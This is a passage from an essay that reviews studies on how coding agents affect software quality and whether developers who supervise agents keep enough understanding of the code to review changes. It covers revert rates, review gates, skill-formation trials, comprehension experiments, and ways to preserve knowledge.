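A blog post, 7ynk3r's *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), gives much more dramatic figures from a later DORA report on the return on investment in AI. It says that AI adoption goes with a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. These can't describe the same teams over the same period unless the number of pull requests fell by more than half:

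1.6 ÷ 3.42 ≈ 0.47.

The post also says that teams complete more coding tasks with AI, so the two figures probably come from different groups. Its other figure, a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%, is more plausible but comes from a model. None of these second-hand numbers is a good basis for estimating how many more incidents a team should expect.

### The tools, the tasks or the gates?

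A revert rate covers only merged code. In Kraishan's data, projects merged 83% of Codex's pull requests, 76% of people's and 43% of Copilot's. Copilot's merged changes had a revert rate close to people's, but because projects merged a much smaller share of its pull requests, its unfiltered output may have been considerably worse than people's.

Gates don't explain Codex's low revert rate as easily. The data include review records for only 5.4% of its pull requests, compared with 51.2% of Copilot's. If most of Codex's other pull requests had no reviewer, it may have written better code, received easier tasks, or worked in projects where fewer people were looking for faults.

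The same caution applies to most of the reassuring results. Borg and colleagues handed over only code that had passed the acceptance tests. Meta's automatic merges rarely lead to reverts, but its system selects the safest changes. Reverts stayed flat at the company that doubled its pull requests, but people there also read less of the code.

The choice of task matters as much. Kraishan suggests that developers may give agents small, well-specified jobs. If the shop's developer has an agent update the help pages while she rewrites the refund rules herself, her code will probably have more faults than the agent's. A fair comparison would assign the same tasks at random to people and agents, put all the results through the same checks, and follow the merged code for at least several months. None of these studies made such a comparison.

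Pan and colleagues provide the best evidence on gates because they compared the same agents on the same tasks. Agents did worse when they built on agent-written code, except where the earlier tests still passed. The comparison isn't fully random, since agents probably passed the earlier tests more often in simpler projects, but it suggests that a team should stop an agent from moving on while any old test is failing, as the shop's CI does.

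Google Cloud (2025) explains DORA's results in a similar way. It says that teams without strong automated testing, mature version control and fast feedback become less stable as the number of changes grows. The survey results fit that explanation but don't prove it.

According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify reviewed its quality controls after the number of code changes it merged each month more than doubled, and changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll back releases.

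The shop is too small to measure whether its agent writes worse code than its staff. If it merges 300 changes a year and 5% are faulty, it has only about 15 faults to divide among agents, people and kinds of task. It can still record which check should have caught each fault. If five of the 15 exposed one customer's data to another, the shop needs a test for that, whoever wrote the code.

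## Do supervisors keep the understanding that supervision needs?

Several of the gates in a supervised process work only if someone knows the code well enough to see what is wrong with a change. Many people worry that agents wear this knowledge away. The argument goes like this:

1. A reviewer has to know the code to judge a change to it.
2. People get to know code mostly by writing it and reading it.
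3. Agents do the writing, and they write so much that people read less of it carefully.
4. People who supervise agents will therefore lose the knowledge that supervision depends on.

This loss is often called *cognitive debt*. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines it as the gap between how well a person or team understands the software and how well they need to understand it for their work. In the discussions it analyzed, software engineers described gaps that became apparent when they had to change or explain code.

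The worry is older than AI. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating a control room leaves the operators to handle emergencies but takes away the everyday practice that would prepare them. A related problem is *automation complacency*, in which people who monitor a machine that is usually right tend to stop checking it closely, even if they know as much as ever. For example, the shop's developer could understand the login code perfectly and still not look at it.

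### Does a reviewer have to know the code?

Reviewers seem to think that knowing the code helps them review it. Most of the programmers in the 2013 Microsoft survey said that people who know the files give different feedback, usually deeper, and people who already know the code do most reviews. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt that knowing their code deeply helped them fix failures in live software faster. These are opinions and habits, but they are consistent with each other.

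*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) points out, though, that no one person ever had to understand an entire system, as long as the team together understood enough to change it safely. The shop can manage if one developer knows the refund rules and another knows the login system, but it has a problem if nobody knows the refund rules.

A supervisor could also ask an agent to explain the code when she needs to know something, which probably works for many questions. But the explanation can be wrong, and in the experiment on assertions, incomplete explanations made programmers more confident than no explanation did.

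### Learning a new library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized trial, conducted for Anthropic, of how AI affects learning. The 52 participants programmed in Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half could use a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

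Anthropic reports average quiz scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, though the paper's gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, which test a skill supervisors need when an agent's code fails. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, against one with AI) and had to solve them on their own.

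They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
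| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, which is level with the people who had no AI:

(2 × 86 + 3 × 68 + 7 × 65) ÷ 12 ≈ 69%.

Using AI doesn't have to stop people from learning, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the main result. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The groups were also tiny, and the best-scoring one had only two people.

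People who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so the learning seems to come from working out the code rather than from typing it.

Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, since agents require less of the user, but they didn't test an agent. They also measured knowledge within minutes of a short exercise, so their results may not apply to months of work on one codebase.

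### Understanding code you have just produced

*(Im)Paired Programming*, an experiment from July 2026, tested an agent with 54 computer science students at two US colleges. They had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board, where players place two symbols per turn. The experiment randomly assigned each student one of two tools, both running GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files and summarized its edits, which the student could accept or reject. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only short, generic examples, so the student had to write most of the code. The instructions didn't mention any test of understanding.

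The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

| Question | Correct with agent | Correct with chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
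| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so the students who used the agent barely recognized their own code. But reviewers rarely need to recognize a snippet. The last question is closer to a reviewer's job, and the groups did equally well on it. The researchers suggest that those questions may have been too easy, or that people who use agents still understand how the website behaves, but not its code.

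Next, the students had 20 minutes to add three features to their own game, including a reset button, and this time everyone used the chatbot. The two groups did about equally well. According to the researchers, the agent gave students better code to start from but left them understanding less of it, and the two effects cancelled out. They estimate the effects at about +18 and −20 percentage points, but their statistical model relies on correlations, so these estimates are less certain than the comparison between the groups.

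The students' scores also varied with how they reviewed the agent's work. The seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, and the six who let edits through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, so their way of reviewing may not have caused the difference. They still scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%, which suggests that reading an agent's code teaches less than writing it. The students with the agent rated their own understanding lower but still preferred to use an agent. One student asked what the point of learning all this was when AI could build it.

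The comparison group used a limited chatbot, so the experiment can't show how an agent compares with no AI. A language model wrote the questions, though the researchers found few errors in the samples they checked.

In *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues had 69 people, 14 of them professional developers, do one task with any AI tools they liked and one without AI. Participants then answered questions about their code, which they could look at. The median completeness score was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without, while the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without. After adjusting for experience and the task, AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (95% interval from 1 to 11). A company might reasonably accept that loss in exchange for so much more finished work.

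The results varied widely around this average, however. Bachelor's students answered almost as well with AI as without. AI helped most with writing a set of tests from scratch, a task that only about a dozen master's students did. They answered an average of 55% of the questions correctly with AI and 93% without. If the pattern is real, AI reduces understanding most on the tasks people are most tempted to give it.

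Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, used a test that is closer to reviewing. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and developers, wrote one short piece of Java on their own and another with a chat model, then looked for faults that the experimenter had planted in each. On average, they found 11% more faults in the code they had written themselves and worked 20% faster. Participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task did significantly worse.

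This supports the idea that writing code makes it easier to find faults in it. But the code was recently written, and people forget their own work too. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether the advantage lasts six months.

Some smaller studies found no loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), which had 15 participants, GitHub Copilot improved people's performance on existing code but not their understanding of it. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 21 people that found no major difference in understanding with and without AI.

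*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) studied ten experienced developers using Copilot. For eight of them, performance and understanding matched. Of the other two, one passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other passed only 31 but explained it well. Passing tests is therefore not a reliable sign that the author understands the change.

### Do people stop paying attention?

*I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Monderin and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines, each with a different level of experience, from under a year to over ten years. They used an agent called Cline to write a script that would find a particular Excel file and copy some of its data into a new one. All four concentrated while the agent was planning. Once it started producing code and messages, two looked around the room, and a third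 made the remark in the paper's title. They accepted the code when the new Excel file looked right. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script had, and only two could summarize what the first one did.

Four people can show that something happens, but not how often. If half of all engineers could recall the number of functions, four in a row would still fail about 6% of the time, since

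0.5⁴ ≈ 6%.

With a result of two in four, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Nobody wrote the script by hand for comparison, and people may not remember how many functions a script has even when they wrote it themselves. It is also sensible not to read a small script closely when you can check its output by opening a file. Catalan and colleagues call the study formative and plan to recruit more people.

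Appelt and Glauben (2026) found a similar pattern in a somewhat larger experiment, *From Assistants to Agents*. They had 24 developers work on existing code with Copilot's agent mode or its question-and-answer mode. The agent cut the average time by 61.7%, but the code wasn't significantly more correct. The developers moved from active collaboration to passive supervision.

### What happens in real projects

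The best evidence against the worry comes from Awan (2026), a study presented at the software engineering conference ESEM in October 2026. It followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in projects without agent activity. If agents made people complacent, the 669 developers should have started to code less, test less and review less carefully.

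In the projects with agents that Awan studied, coding effort stayed stable, pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, and all three measures of testing improved a little. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient, but the same thing happened in the projects without agents. Awan concludes that wider changes in software development explain the decline in reviewing better than the arrival of agents does.

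This study covers far more people than any of the experiments and is based on their normal work. But it measures activity rather than understanding. An agent can write a long description and several tests in seconds, so more of both could mean that developers are being more careful or that they are delegating more. Developers in the comparison projects may also have been using AI privately, so AI could still have caused the decline in both groups. The study of AI research projects, which found fewer comments per line on pull requests with and without signs of AI use, has the same ambiguity.

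Other records suggest that developers who use AI don't always write less. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used two years of data from the code editors of 800 professional developers, and those who used AI wrote and edited more over time. They mostly used assistants inside an editor, though, not agents. By contrast, *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, 2025) found that after Copilot arrived, the most experienced contributors to open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code, while their own code output fell by 19%.

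The third step of the argument is therefore only partly right. Some experienced people write less, but they may spend more time reading, as the engineers in Chen and Stratton's firm records did. Each line seems to get less attention than before. Nobody has measured whether months of extra, hurried reading make up for less writing.

### Ways to keep the knowledge

Many ideas exist for helping people keep their knowledge of the code, but almost none have been tested. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

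The easiest approach is for authors to explain their changes. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, a post in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, suggests that they list their design decisions and the alternatives they rejected in the pull request description. The post doesn't test this, and an agent can write the description too. A conversation is harder to delegate. The shop's reviewer could ask the author why links with no creation time should count as expired, and would soon find out whether the author had thought about it.

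Developers could also write some of the code themselves. Claude Code has a Learning mode that asks the user to write small parts. Anthropic mentions this mode alongside the results of Shen and Tamkin's trial, but the trial didn't test it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student who described rewriting AI code until it made sense before using it, but this is a single account. Retyping code without thinking about it probably achieves little, judging by the quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's trial. If the shop's developers tried writing some code themselves, they should probably start with the refund rules, where the shop most needs someone who can spot a mistake.

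Tools could make people think before they see the answer. *Faster but Not Wiser* suggests that an assistant ask the programmer to predict the solution, then highlight where its own solution differs from the prediction. Catalan and colleagues propose something similar, based on research in which people judged an AI's answers more accurately when the system slowed them down first, but they haven't tried it with a coding agent. The same principle applies to showing reviewers an AI's comments only after they have submitted their own.

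Many teams already require approval from whoever owns the code. GitHub, for example, lets a team list the people who must approve changes to particular files. The best-informed person then reviews each change, but the knowledge stays with that person. Xu warns that the maintenance burden already falls on a shrinking number of experts. Adding a less experienced second reviewer might spread the knowledge, but it would take more reviewing time. I know of no trial that has measured a team's understanding before and after it adopted either practice.

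The shop could at least check whether it has a problem with Oertel and colleagues' test. Twice a year, someone could plant five faults in a copy of the refund code and ask the developer responsible for it to find them without an agent. If she finds only one in an afternoon, the shop should address the problem before it lets an agent make the next change to the refund rules.
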